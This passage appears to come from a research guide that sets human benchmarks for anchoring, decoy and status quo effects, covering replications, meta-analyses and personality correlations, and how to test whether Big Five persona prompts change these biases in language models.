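The benchmark for anchoring is people's average shift towards the anchor, measured on the same questions and anchors that the model is given. On the da Vinci question, a model with an index near 0.50 responds about as strongly as the medical students did. An index of 0.05 would be too weak to match them, and an index of 1 too strong. The comparison works only if the model can't reliably answer the question without an anchor. If it already gives 1452 as da Vinci's birth year, an index of zero shows only that it has learned the date.

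Research has not established whether any Big Five trait increases or decreases anchoring. McElroy and Dowd found more anchoring in people high in openness, while Caputo found less, so neither an increase nor a decrease under a high-openness prompt shows that a model is human-like.

Requiring that personas make no difference to anchoring would also be a mistake. Researchers can put the same question to a model hundreds of times and average out most of the noise, which they can't do with a person. A score that precise should be compared with a human correlation corrected for measurement error, which nobody can calculate with any confidence until a standard anchoring task measures individual susceptibility reliably.

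## Setting the human benchmark for decoy effects

People's average response to a decoy is a usable benchmark for a language model, but mainly when numbers describe the options. In the experiment that introduced the effect, decoys raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points. The effect usually disappears when the options are shown as photographs or described in words, and some experiments have found a reversed effect. There is no good evidence on whether the decoy effect varies with any Big Five trait.

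### Why a decoy breaks a basic rule of choice

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A decoy is asymmetrically dominated, meaning the target dominates it but the competitor doesn't. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, described six-packs of beer by price and a quality rating out of 100, and tried four kinds of decoy.

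| Option | Price | Quality | Compared with the target | Compared with the competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 | | Cheaper but worse |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 | Better but dearer | |
| Range decoy | $1.80 | 40 | Same price, worse | Cheaper but worse |
| Extreme range decoy | $1.80 | 30 | Same price, much worse | Cheaper but worse |
| Frequency decoy | $2.20 | 50 | Same quality, dearer | Cheaper but worse |
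| Range-frequency decoy | $2.20 | 40 | Dearer and worse | Cheaper but worse |

Each set of options contained at most one decoy. The target and the competitor are easy to swap. Adding a beer that costs $3.00 and has a quality of 70 makes the $2.60 beer the target.

A rise in the target's share breaks a rule called regularity, which holds that adding an option can't make people more likely to choose one of the original options. If A is a set of options and B is a larger set that contains all of A, then for every option x in A

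Pr(x chosen from A) ≥ Pr(x chosen from B)

To see why, suppose each shopper ranks all three beers and buys the highest-ranked one on sale. Anyone who buys the target when all three are on sale ranks it first, so they would still buy it if the decoy were removed. The target therefore has at least as many buyers without the decoy as with it. This still holds if people's rankings change from day to day, provided the changes don't depend on which beers are on sale. So if the target's share rises when the decoy is added, some people's choice between the target and the competitor must depend on a beer they don't want.

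A decoy can also break a stricter rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, without breaking regularity. Suppose 40 of 100 people choose the target and 60 the competitor, and a decoy then takes 10 people from the competitor. The target's overall share is still 40%, but its share among people who choose either of the original options rises from 40% to 44%. Heath and Chatterjee's meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* (1995), found that decoys broke the stricter rule for both lower-quality and higher-quality targets, but broke regularity only for higher-quality ones. A model that shows no rise in the overall share of a cheap, low-quality target may therefore still resemble people.

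Two other effects involve a third option. In the similarity effect, a new option that nothing dominates takes most of its share from the option it resembles. In the compromise effect, an option gains share because a new, more extreme option puts it in the middle. Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found all three effects in a single perceptual task, and *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice* argues that they are special cases of one principle. But a tester can't treat them as interchangeable. A beer that is slightly worse than the target but slightly cheaper is not a decoy, because the target doesn't dominate it, and the similarity effect predicts that it will take customers from the target.

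### The first experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto tested 153 business students on six kinds of product, including cars, restaurants and televisions. Decoys raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for televisions. Hardly anyone chose the decoy. A rough 95% confidence interval for the average is 6 to 12 points, assuming the students' answers about different products were independent.

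The decoy's effect depended on its position. Both kinds of range decoy raised the target's share by 13 points, compared with 8 for the range-frequency decoy and 4 for the frequency decoy. The extreme range decoy had no more effect than the moderate one. This counts against the explanation that a very poor beer stretches the range of quality and makes the competitor's 20-point advantage look smaller, because the extreme decoy should then have had a bigger effect.

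The effect was much smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks after the first session, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. The target's share was 53% without the decoy and 56% with it. Huber and colleagues suggest that students often just repeated their earlier choices. A language model that answers each question in a fresh conversation can't do that, so the 9-point difference between groups is the closer comparison.

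### The dispute over pictures and words

In 2014, two papers in the *Journal of Marketing Research* questioned whether decoys work outside simple tables of numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran several experiments that kept the options nearly the same but changed how people saw one attribute. People saw a gamble's chance of winning either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality either as a rating or as a sample image.

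| Choice | How people saw the attribute | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles for $197 or $516 (507 people) | Percentage | 14% | 28% |
| | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles for $12 or $33 (791 people) | Percentage | 21% | 37% |
| | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions (240 people) | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| | Image | 53% | 35% |

Frederick and colleagues asked another group to estimate the chances from the wheels. The average answers were 71% and 28%, and the true figures were 73% and 28%, so misreading the wheels doesn't explain the difference.

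Across all the experiments, a significant decoy effect appeared in four of the five tests that used only numbers, and in two of the five that added a picture or verbal description to the numbers. It appeared in none of the 27 tests where people could see, taste or touch at least one attribute, or read about it without numbers. Adding diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between normal grape and normal cherry cut normal grape's share from 53% to 39%, although this fell just short of significance. Adding a bottle labelled "Duck Fart Spring Water" significantly cut the share of the other spring water, from 70% to 52%.

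Even the four successes with numbers are slightly weaker evidence than they look. In one, a web survey of 4,033 people, the target's raw share fell from 29% to 28%, and the effect appeared only after Frederick and colleagues adjusted for people who seemed to be clicking at random.

They also failed to replicate the most famous example, a choice between subscriptions to *The Economist*. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely reported that a decoy raised the share choosing the more expensive subscription from 32% to 84% in one of his classes. This 52-point rise is a poor benchmark, and the example is probably in a model's training text.

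*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, with 23 kinds of product. Only 11 succeeded, fewer than the studies' statistical power would predict if the effect were general. The effect appeared no more often than chance would produce when the studies used pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions.

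Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect depends on conditions that many of the failed tests did not meet. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, list the obstacles they identified:

- People already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor.
- People have trouble noticing that the target dominates the decoy.
- People differ in how much weight they give each attribute.
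- People strongly like or dislike the decoy.

These conditions explain some of the failures. The spring water's name was presumably off-putting, and many people simply like cherry more than grape. If 80% of people have a firm favourite and a decoy shifts the other 20% by 30 points, the overall rise is only 6 points, which a study of 260 people would probably miss. (These figures are invented, but the Kool-Aid studies had about that many participants.)

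The wheel results are harder to explain this way, because people understood the chances and almost never chose the decoy. Rath and colleagues also describe an experiment with films that met all the conditions and still found an effect of zero. The reply therefore narrows the claim about where decoys work but doesn't fully explain why they so often fail.

### Newer evidence on where decoys work

Numerals can't be strictly necessary for the decoy effect. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, point out that animals show the effect without numerals, and that people show a smaller version of it when judging the size of shapes. Researchers have tested cats, hummingbirds and honeybees, among other animals.

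Experiments on the decoy effect in charts have had mixed results. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes three online experiments with scatterplots. Two found good evidence of a decoy effect, and the third was inconclusive. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects*, reproduced the effect with tables of everyday options such as phone plans, but found a weaker effect when they showed the same options in bar charts.

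*How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (2025) reports a similar bias in a large set of British wine purchases. Buyers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others in the choice set, and the preference was stronger when a wine dominated more of the others. This is some evidence that the effect exists outside the laboratory, but it is weaker than experimental evidence because sellers don't choose which wines to offer at random.

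The effect can also be short-lived. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023), in *Fast then slow*, had people choose quickly among options with an objective value and let them revise their choice. People favoured the target in the first seconds, but the effect shrank or disappeared as they changed their minds. It lasted only when the options were about equally good. A model that reasons at length before answering might therefore show a smaller effect than one that answers at once, and both could be human-like.

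### Reversed effects and hidden dominance

In some experiments, a decoy helps the competitor, which researchers call a repulsion effect. Spektor and colleagues reported this for rectangles arranged in a triangle on a screen, although rectangles in a row had produced the usual effect. Hamilton, Hong and Chernev (2007), in *Perceptual Focus Effects in Choice*, found that adding inferior options can also reverse the usual effect, depending on whether people think intuitively or analytically.

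Rath and colleagues suspect that many perceptual decoys weren't really decoys. Suppose people have to pick the rectangle with the largest area. The target is 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. If width and height are compared separately, the decoy is asymmetrically dominated, since it is as wide as the target but shorter, while it is wider than the competitor. But someone who judges only area sees two rectangles of 50 square units and one of 40, so the target and the competitor both beat the decoy.

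Suppose people compare the options in pairs, and an option earns a point for each clear win. The target and the competitor tie with each other. If only the target beats the decoy, the target leads by 1 to 0. If both beat the decoy, they have a point each, and the decoy gives neither an advantage.

To test this, Rath and colleagues designed star shapes and asked people to judge how much sand it would take to fill each one out to a full square. When shown two shapes at a time, people recognised that the target beat the decoy more often than they recognised that the competitor beat it, by 18 percentage points for stars but only 8.5 for rectangles. The researchers then showed people three shapes at a time, arranged in a triangle. With stars, 42 students chose the target over the competitor 53.7% of the time, significantly more than half. With rectangles, 68 students did so 50.0% of the time,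 so the reversal that Spektor and colleagues had reported did not reappear. A reanalysis of data from another of Spektor's experiments, which used bars, also found no significant effect in either direction.

The layout seems to matter because it changes which comparisons are easy. In another experiment, people rated the ease of comparisons on a seven-point scale. They rated comparing the target with the decoy as 0.71 points easier than comparing the competitor with the decoy when the rectangles were side by side, but only 0.41 points easier when one was diagonally above the other.

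The comparison between stars and rectangles is confounded, however, because people also did different tasks with them. Rectangles showed some asymmetry when presented in pairs but produced no decoy effect. The safest course for a tester is to present the target with the decoy, then the competitor with the decoy, before showing all three together. If a model calculates a price per unit and finds that both the target and the competitor beat the decoy, the test can't measure a decoy effect.

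### How much people differ

People vary widely in how they respond to decoys. Izakson, Zeevi and Levy (2020), in *Attraction to similar options*, found pairs of gambles between which each participant was roughly indifferent, then added decoys and recorded 256 choices per person. On average, the 38 people in the first experiment chose the target 52% of the time, and the 81 in the replication chose it 53% of the time. But individual rates in the first experiment ranged from 38% to 68%.

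Only seven of the 38 people (18%) chose the target significantly more or less often than half the time, and two of those seven favoured the competitor. The other 31 may still have been affected, because even with 256 choices, a person's rate has to reach about 57% to be significantly above half. Someone with a true rate of 55% would reach that only about a third of the time. Some of the variation between people was real. If everyone had a true rate of 52%, about three people would have had significant results, and an observed rate of 38% would have been extremely unlikely.

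The published results imply that people's rates had a standard deviation of about 5 points. Chance alone would produce about 3, so the scores' reliability is roughly 0.6. That is good for a susceptibility score, but few studies ask each person to make 256 choices. The table shows the effect of using fewer choices, assuming that people differ as much as they did in this experiment, that the true correlation with a trait is 0.30, and that the trait questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80.

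| Decoy choices per person | Reliability of the score | Correlation to expect | People needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 2,300 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 850 |
| 256 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 180 |

Researchers can avoid individual scores by giving each person one choice, with or without a decoy, and comparing the decoy's average effect among extraverts and introverts. But this design needs even more people. If a decoy raises the target's share by 12 points among extraverts and 6 among introverts, a study needs about 8,700 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

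Switching between options is also an unreliable sign of susceptibility to decoys. Huber and colleagues compared students' choices across two sessions and found 69 cases where a student chose the target with the decoy present and the competitor without it. They also found 40 cases of the opposite switch, which suggests that students often changed their minds for other reasons. The decoy therefore probably caused fewer than half of the 69 switches.

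### Personality and susceptibility

A search of PubMed, a database of biomedical research, found no study that measured the Big Five and susceptibility to decoys in the same people. One may exist elsewhere, since much decoy research appears in marketing journals, most of which PubMed doesn't cover. Until someone finds or runs such a study, the correlation between each Big Five trait and the decoy effect is unknown.

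The nearest evidence is about thinking styles, which are not Big Five traits. Among more than 600 members of an online consumer panel, people who relied heavily on intuition showed a larger decoy effect. How much they relied on rational thinking made no difference to the size of the effect.

Barokas and Gamliel (2023), in *The Moderating Role of Decisiveness in the Attraction Effect*, found that the size of the attraction effect depended on how decisive people were. But decisiveness was also related to how people reversed their preferences when there was no decoy, so at least part of the result may reflect general inconsistency in people's choices.

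The evidence on impulsivity is less direct. In *Do Genes Play a Role in the Decoy Effect?*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had 359 Chinese students choose between portable hard disks. Students with a genotype that earlier research had linked to impulsivity showed a stronger decoy effect, but only when prices were not high. This supports a role for impulsivity only if the genotype affects impulsivity and impulsivity in turn affects how people respond to decoys. Finding the difference only at lower prices also makes it more likely to be due to chance.

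Perception and experience may matter too. Izakson and colleagues found that people who more readily saw a row of dots as separate groups were more affected by decoys, with correlations of about 0.31 and 0.25 in the two experiments. In the wine data, people who bought wine often were far less biased than those who bought it rarely. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) included product knowledge as a possible cause in their model of the effect. Human data might therefore be a better benchmark for a persona prompt that describes a wine expert than for one that describes an extravert, though only for choices about wine.

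Temporary states can't stand in for traits, and there is little evidence on how they change decoy effects. There seems to be no good direct test of fatigue. The closest is *Influence of divided attention on the attraction effect in multialternative choice*, in which 33 people chose the target more often while doing a second task related to the choice. An unrelated second task didn't have that effect. If tired people also have less attention to spare, they might be more susceptible to decoys. But *Caffeine's complex influence on the attraction effect* found a larger effect after 200 mg of caffeine, which normally makes people more alert. It didn't find this at 125 mg or for hypothetical choices.

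Findings on age also show no clear direction. Di Crosta and colleagues (2023), in *Changing Decisions*, write that people of all ages are susceptible, while the title of a 2005 paper by Kim and Hasher includes the phrase "superior performance by older adults".

### The benchmark for each kind of display

The human benchmark is strongest when people find the two options about equally attractive, each option is described by two numbers, and the decoy is obviously worse than the target but not the other option. A rise of 6 to 12 points is a reasonable general expectation, but results from people given the same options as the model are a much better benchmark. The three experiments with numbers in the table above produced rises of 14, 16 and 24 points, so a model with a rise of 20 points isn't necessarily more biased than people.

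| Display | What people do | What to expect from a human-like model |
|---|---|---|
| Two numerical attributes, one choice per person | The target's share usually rises, by 9 points on average in the first experiment | A rise of similar size with the same options |
| Two numerical attributes, many choices per person | People near indifference choose the target 52% to 53% of the time | A small average preference for the target |
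| Numbers with a picture or verbal description | Two of five tests found an effect | No clear expectation |
| Pictures or verbal descriptions without numbers | Usually no effect, and occasionally a reversal | Little or no rise |
| Bar charts | A smaller effect than with tables | A smaller rise than with a table of the same options |

Because a language model reads everything as text, a tester can easily make the mistake of describing options in words instead of numbers. Replacing "battery 6,000 mAh" with "excellent battery life" changes the relevant human benchmark from the first row of the table to the fourth. A large decoy effect would be human-like with numbers but not with verbal descriptions.

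## Setting the human benchmark for status quo bias and aversion to change

People choose an option more often when it is the existing state or the default. The average size of that effect is a usable benchmark for a language model, but it has to come from the same task the model is given, because the effect varies so much between tasks. People who are more open to experience say they like change slightly more than others do, but this doesn't show that defaults influence them less.

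### The highway budget and other decisions

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students, mostly first-years in business, a series of hypothetical decisions. In one, a National Highway Safety Commission divides a fixed budget between making cars safer and making highways safer. The neutral version listed four possible splits. In the other versions, the commission already used one of the four, and students could keep it or shift money between the programmes. Each student saw only one version.

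| Split (cars–highways) | Share choosing it as the status quo | Share choosing it in the neutral version | Share choosing it when another split was the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| 60–40 | 37% | 21% | 6% |
| 50–50 | 32% | 21% | 24% |
| 30–70 | 54% | 39% | 28% |

Making each split the status quo in turn separates the bias from the popularity of the splits. The four neutral shares have to average 25%, and without any bias the four status quo shares would average 25% too. They average 44%, so the bias is 19 percentage points. (The neutral shares come from only 28 students, so the figures for single splits are rough.)

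Samuelson and Zeckhauser then fitted two equations to all the decisions of this kind, which had two, three or four options:

share as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share as an alternative to the status quo = 0.83 × neutral share

An option that half of people choose in the neutral version should therefore be chosen by about 59% when it is the status quo, and one that only 10% choose should rise to about 25%, so the least popular options gain the most.

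In another question, students decided how much water a town should get in a drought, and the status quo worked much like an anchor. Raising the previous allocation from 100,000 to 300,000 acre-feet raised the average answer from 153,000 to 200,000. This gives an anchoring index of about 0.24, calculated from averages instead of medians.

Sticking with an earlier choice isn't enough to show a bias. Some students leased aircraft for an airline when the forecast was good, and again when it was bad. In one version, 79% kept the same fleet. But 57% of them had the large fleet in the bad year, compared with 43% of students who faced the bad forecast first, and the difference was not significant. Most of those who kept their fleet may have done so because they preferred it.

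The same problem affects evidence from real decisions. Every year, members of a large American pension scheme for teachers could change how they split their contributions between bonds and shares at no cost, yet only 28% had ever done so. But new and longstanding members of the same age chose fairly similar splits, so this inertia is weak evidence of bias.

Harvard employees' choices of health plan provide better evidence. Among employees aged 52 to 61, 50% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the traditional Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with 25% of new enrollees. But part of that gap may reflect a real drawback to switching. 466 members of the traditional plan moved to a cheaper version that still let them choose their own doctors within a year of its introduction.

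### What reproduced and what didn't

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the scenarios in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 Americans recruited online. They used only the four-option versions.

| Scenario | Result in the replication |
|---|---|
| Highway budget | Reproduced in both experiments, for all four splits |
| Choice between college jobs | Reproduced, though not significantly for every option |
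| Choice between investments | Reproduced more weakly, and also not significantly for every option |
| Colour of a new car | No colour showed a consistent effect across the two experiments |

In the smallest effect for the highway budget, the odds of people choosing a split were 2.47 times as high when it was the status quo as when it was an alternative. At that odds ratio, if 20% of people choose a split when it is an alternative, 38% would choose it when it is the status quo.

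The replication also removed two weaknesses of the original. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had always listed the status quo first, so some students may have chosen it because it came first. Xiao and colleagues randomised the order. They also made participants answer questions about the scenario, including what the status quo was, before showing them the options. The budget result held with both changes, so neither list order nor careless reading can explain it.

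The failure to replicate the effect with car colours was a surprise because the original effect was large. In the original study, 53% of students chose red when it was the status quo, compared with 15% when another colour was. Xiao and colleagues suggest that most people know which colours they like, and that changing the colour of a car on order costs nothing. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them. A tester should therefore not expect a human-like model to favour the status quo when one option is clearly more attractive.

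### Five reasons for staying put

People may have very different reasons for staying in pension fund X when fund Y is available, and for each reason, a different change to the situation should weaken the bias.

| Cause | Why the person stays in X | Change that should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Losing X's advantages matters more than gaining Y's | Make Y at least as good as X in every respect |
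| Switching costs | Moving takes time, money or effort | Make the move free and instant |
| Inattention | The person never considers Y | Require an answer, and check that people know their options |
| Implied recommendation | The employer presumably chose X for a good reason | Tell people that a coin toss chose X |
| Preference for doing nothing | A bad result feels worse after acting than after not acting | Make staying in X require an action |

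Samuelson and Zeckhauser argued that switching costs and loss aversion can't fully explain their results. Their scenarios left little room for switching costs, and the bias appeared even in decisions that didn't mention gains or losses, such as the highway budget and the car colour. The argument about loss aversion is weaker now that the colour result has failed to reproduce. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also acknowledge that students could have assumed the commission had good reasons for its existing highway budget, which would be a sensible inference rather than a bias.

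An experiment can separate a preference for the status quo from a preference for doing nothing. Suppose half of a company's new employees choose fund X over fund Y when they have no current fund. Existing employees are all in X, and the company randomly divides them into two groups. Unless they send in a form, people in the first group stay in X and people in the second move to Y on 1 January. X is the status quo for both groups, but doing nothing keeps only the first group in X.

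If people favour only the status quo, X should do equally well in both groups, with perhaps 65% in each. If they favour only doing nothing, X might get 65% in the first group and 35% in the second. A mixture is also possible. If X gets 70% and 45%, the preference for the status quo adds 7.5 points to its share in both groups, while the preference for doing nothing adds 12.5 points in the first group and subtracts 12.5 in the second. (All these figures are invented.)

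Someone who forgot the form, or who took the automatic outcome as the company's advice, would look the same as someone who preferred to do nothing. So the company would also have to remind people of the deadline and explain that a coin toss had decided their group. Xiao and colleagues cite some evidence that the preferences for the status quo and for inaction operate independently, so a tester shouldn't use one to measure the other.

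### The endowment effect

The endowment effect is the tendency to demand more to give something up than one would pay to get it. *The endowment effect, loss aversion, and status quo bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an economist who bought wine for about $10 a bottle that would now sell for $200. He sometimes drinks it, but would neither sell a bottle for $200 nor buy another at that price.

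That example shows both effects, which is one reason people confuse them. The endowment effect is a gap between two prices, while status quo bias is a difference in how often people choose an option. Only the endowment effect requires someone to own something, so the highway survey could measure status quo bias even though nobody taking it owned the budget.

One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions falls between the two. Students imagined running a firm that could move between an old office and a newer, better located one, with the new landlord paying for the move. Those in the old office would pay more rent to move, on average about 10% of the newer office's rent. Those in the newer office wanted a 22% rent cut to move to the old one. A model might show this price gap and still choose between four budgets without any bias, so testers need to measure price gaps and bias in choices separately.

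### The size of default effects

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 effects from studies with 73,675 participants in total. The studies compared opt-out designs, in which an option applies unless people decline it, with opt-in designs, in which people have to ask for it. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the opt-out design raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

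This difference is between two opposite defaults. If both defaults are equally strong, a tester who compares one of them with a neutral version should expect about half that difference, or 14 points. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations predict smaller differences for two equally popular options, with 17 points between opposite defaults and 8.5 points between a default and the neutral version.

The effects also varied widely around the average. Of the 58 effects, 46 were positive and significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller ones on environmental choices. They also had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo, as judged by trained raters.

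The difficulty of opting out made no detectable difference, but the studies hardly varied it. Governments sometimes make opting out harder, as Chile once did when it replaced a tick box with a notarised statement for people who didn't want to donate their organs.

Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that researchers had left unsuccessful studies unpublished. One of their checks even suggested that large effects were missing and raised the average to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

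A later dispute about nudges makes the size of the effect less certain. Nudges, which include defaults, change how a choice is presented but leave people free to choose. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 nudge effects and reported an average d of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data and reduced that average to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when the reanalysis used only the most precise result from each study. Neither estimate was precise enough to establish whether the average effect was zero.

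The blog Data Colada objected to averaging such different nudges at all. Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* agreed that the variation mattered. Maier and colleagues had already written that some nudges might work even if the average effect was zero.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also objects to the corrections because they assume that true effects follow a bell curve. Since about 91% of the published effects were positive, an average near zero then implies that researchers left many negative results unpublished. But the data would look the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. Even under the bell-curve assumption, the positive effects average 0.26 in one model and 0.44 in another.

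The averages of 0.26 and 0.44 include only successful nudges, so they measure how strong those nudges are but not how likely a nudge is to succeed. The average for successful nudges would be positive even if nudges backfired as often as they worked. If effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, the successful nudges would average 0.24.

*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) also reached a negative conclusion after adjusting for publication bias. Neither that result nor the average for all nudges is an estimate for defaults alone, but the 0.68 may well be too high. The replication by Xiao and colleagues is better evidence that the effect is real, because they committed to their hypotheses in advance and published the failed scenario along with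 the successful ones.

### People who say they dislike change

Oreg (2003), in *Resistance to Change*, developed a questionnaire to measure how much people dislike change in general. Respondents rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The scale has four parts:

- Routine seeking: "I'd rather be bored than surprised."
- Emotional reaction: "When I am informed of a change of plans, I tense up a bit."
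- Short-term focus: "Changing plans seems like a real hassle to me."
- Cognitive rigidity: "I don't change my mind easily."

Oreg gave this scale and a Big Five questionnaire to 134 students.

| Trait | Whole scale | Routine seeking | Emotional reaction | Short-term focus | Cognitive rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.15 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
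| Extraversion | −0.16 | −0.29 | −0.11 | −0.22 | 0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.02 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Neuroticism | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.04 |

For the whole scale, only the correlations with openness and neuroticism were significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.35 to −0.02 for openness and from 0.12 to 0.43 for neuroticism. With so few people, there is little reason to think that openness matters more than extraversion. Extraversion correlated more strongly than openness with routine seeking, the part of the scale that seems closest to openness.

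Similar wording probably contributes to the result for neuroticism. Someone who agrees that they worry a lot will tend to agree that a change of plans makes them tense. Neuroticism was unrelated to cognitive rigidity, whose items don't mention stress. The scale was also related much more strongly to attitudes to risk than to any Big Five trait, correlating at 0.47 with risk aversion and at −0.48 with sensation seeking.

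*Dispositional resistance to change* (2008) found that Oreg's scale measured the same thing in 17 countries, although *A Review of Oreg's Dispositional resistance-to-change-scale* criticises both its concept and its method. Research on managers partly agrees with Oreg's findings. *Impact of General Self-Efficacy and Innovativeness on Attitudes Toward Organizational Change* (Šutković, Zakić and Stošiċ, 2026) reports that Verdú-Jover and colleagues found less resistance among managers low in neuroticism and among those high in extraversion, agreeableness or conscientiousness. Oreg's correlation for conscientiousness was in the opposite direction, though not significant.

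Oreg also tested whether the scale predicts behaviour. Among 44 students who had enrolled in courses early, those who scored higher were less likely to report changing their schedules when term began. Each extra point on the six-point scale reduced the odds of a change by an estimated 93%, but the 95% interval runs from 30% to more than 99%. No other trait, including openness, significantly predicted schedule changes. This is unsurprising with 44 students, because detecting a correlation of 0.19 takes about 215 people.

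### Disliking change and accepting a default

Even the course schedule result isn't evidence about status quo bias, because nobody assigned the original schedules at random. On the questionnaire, people report how they feel about change in their lives, while an experiment measures how much more often they choose an option because it is the status quo.

Sometimes the default is a change. When an employer automatically enrols everyone in a pension scheme, part of each employee's pay starts going into savings unless they opt out. Someone who dislikes change might opt out to keep their pay as it was, while someone who likes it might stay enrolled because they never read the notice. Resistance to change would then correlate with rejecting the default.

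Open people may also prefer newer options. They would then leave an established pension fund more often than others do, even if status quo bias were equally strong in both groups. Researchers could test for this by including a version in which neither fund is the status quo, or by making the new fund the status quo for half of the participants.

None of these studies tests whether open people show less status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser and Xiao and colleagues didn't measure personality in their experiments. Jachimowicz and colleagues examined how default effects varied with study design, but not with participants' traits. Westfall and colleagues (2014) studied handedness, which is not a Big Five trait.

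A direct test would need trait scores and randomly assigned defaults for the same people. If the gap between opposite defaults were 33 points among the less open half of participants and 21 points among the more open half, a study would need about 2,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that 12-point difference. Pension or insurance records could provide enough people if researchers also had their trait scores, since the teachers' pension scheme had about 850,000 members in 1986. Researchers would still need new members as a comparison group.

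More open people therefore describe themselves as only slightly less resistant to change. In Oreg's sample, the average resistance score was 3.36, with a standard deviation of 0.59. The correlation of −0.19 predicts a score of about 3.25 for people one standard deviation above the mean in openness and 3.47 for people one standard deviation below. A model that scores 1.5 under a high-openness prompt and 5 under a low-openness prompt exaggerates this small human difference.

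The claim that open people show less status quo bias has no such support, so a model that abandons defaults when given a high-openness prompt can't be called human-like on that basis. The average effect is a better benchmark. Hypothetical scenarios are a better source for it than workplace defaults, because some people at work never read the form. The highway budget scenario is the best candidate because its effect reproduced in both experiments. A tester should make each split of the budget the status quo in turn, randomise the order of the options, and compare the results with those of Xiao and colleagues.

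## Running the comparison on a language model

Testing whether a persona changes a model's susceptibility to a bias takes far more answers than testing for the bias itself, because the result is a difference between two differences. Suppose the decoy effect is 6 percentage points larger under an extraverted persona than under an introverted one. With 100 answers to each version of the question under each persona, the margin of error on that difference is about 20 points.

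### Set the strength of the persona

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, developed a prompting method that suits this purpose well. They describe a character with adjectives that mark one end of a trait, such as "talkative" or "silent" for extraversion, from a list of 104. Qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" adjust the strength, which gives nine levels per trait. In 11 of the 12 models they tried it on, questionnaire scores followed the requested level closely, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80. (The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in 2025.)

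The extreme levels are much too strong for a comparison with people. Going from the lowest level to the highest moved the scores of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by an average of at least 3 points on a five-point scale. In the Norwegian sample, people one standard deviation below the mean in extraversion scored 2.91 and people one above it scored 4.23, a gap of only 1.32 points. A 3-point gap is about 4.5 standard deviations, so the human correlation, if it holds that far out, would predict more than twice the difference in risk-taking that it predicts between those two groups. It is safer to give the model the BFI-2 at all nine levels and use the two levels that score closest to 2.91 and 4.23.

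Each trait level needs several wordings, since a result that depends on one set of adjectives may have little to do with the trait. The adjectives shouldn't describe the behaviour under test, as "adventurous" would in a test of risk-taking. Every new model also needs its own calibration. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, Kao and Volkova gave six small models from 2024 and early 2025 the same trait prompts and found pronounced differences in how the models expressed the traits.

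The best control is a persona with a middle level of extraversion, described with the same number of adjectives. If the control has no persona, as in He and Liu's study, the comparison mixes the effect of extraversion with the effect of playing any character.

Instead of using adjectives, a prompt can describe a real person in detail, but this has worked poorly so far. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, 279 of them from personality tests, and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. The correlation between predicted and real answers averaged 0.20 across 164 outcomes, compared with 0.15 when the model was given only demographic facts such as age, sex and income. Detailed descriptions also differ from each other in many ways at once, so they can't isolate the effect of one trait.

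### Check that the persona works outside the questionnaire

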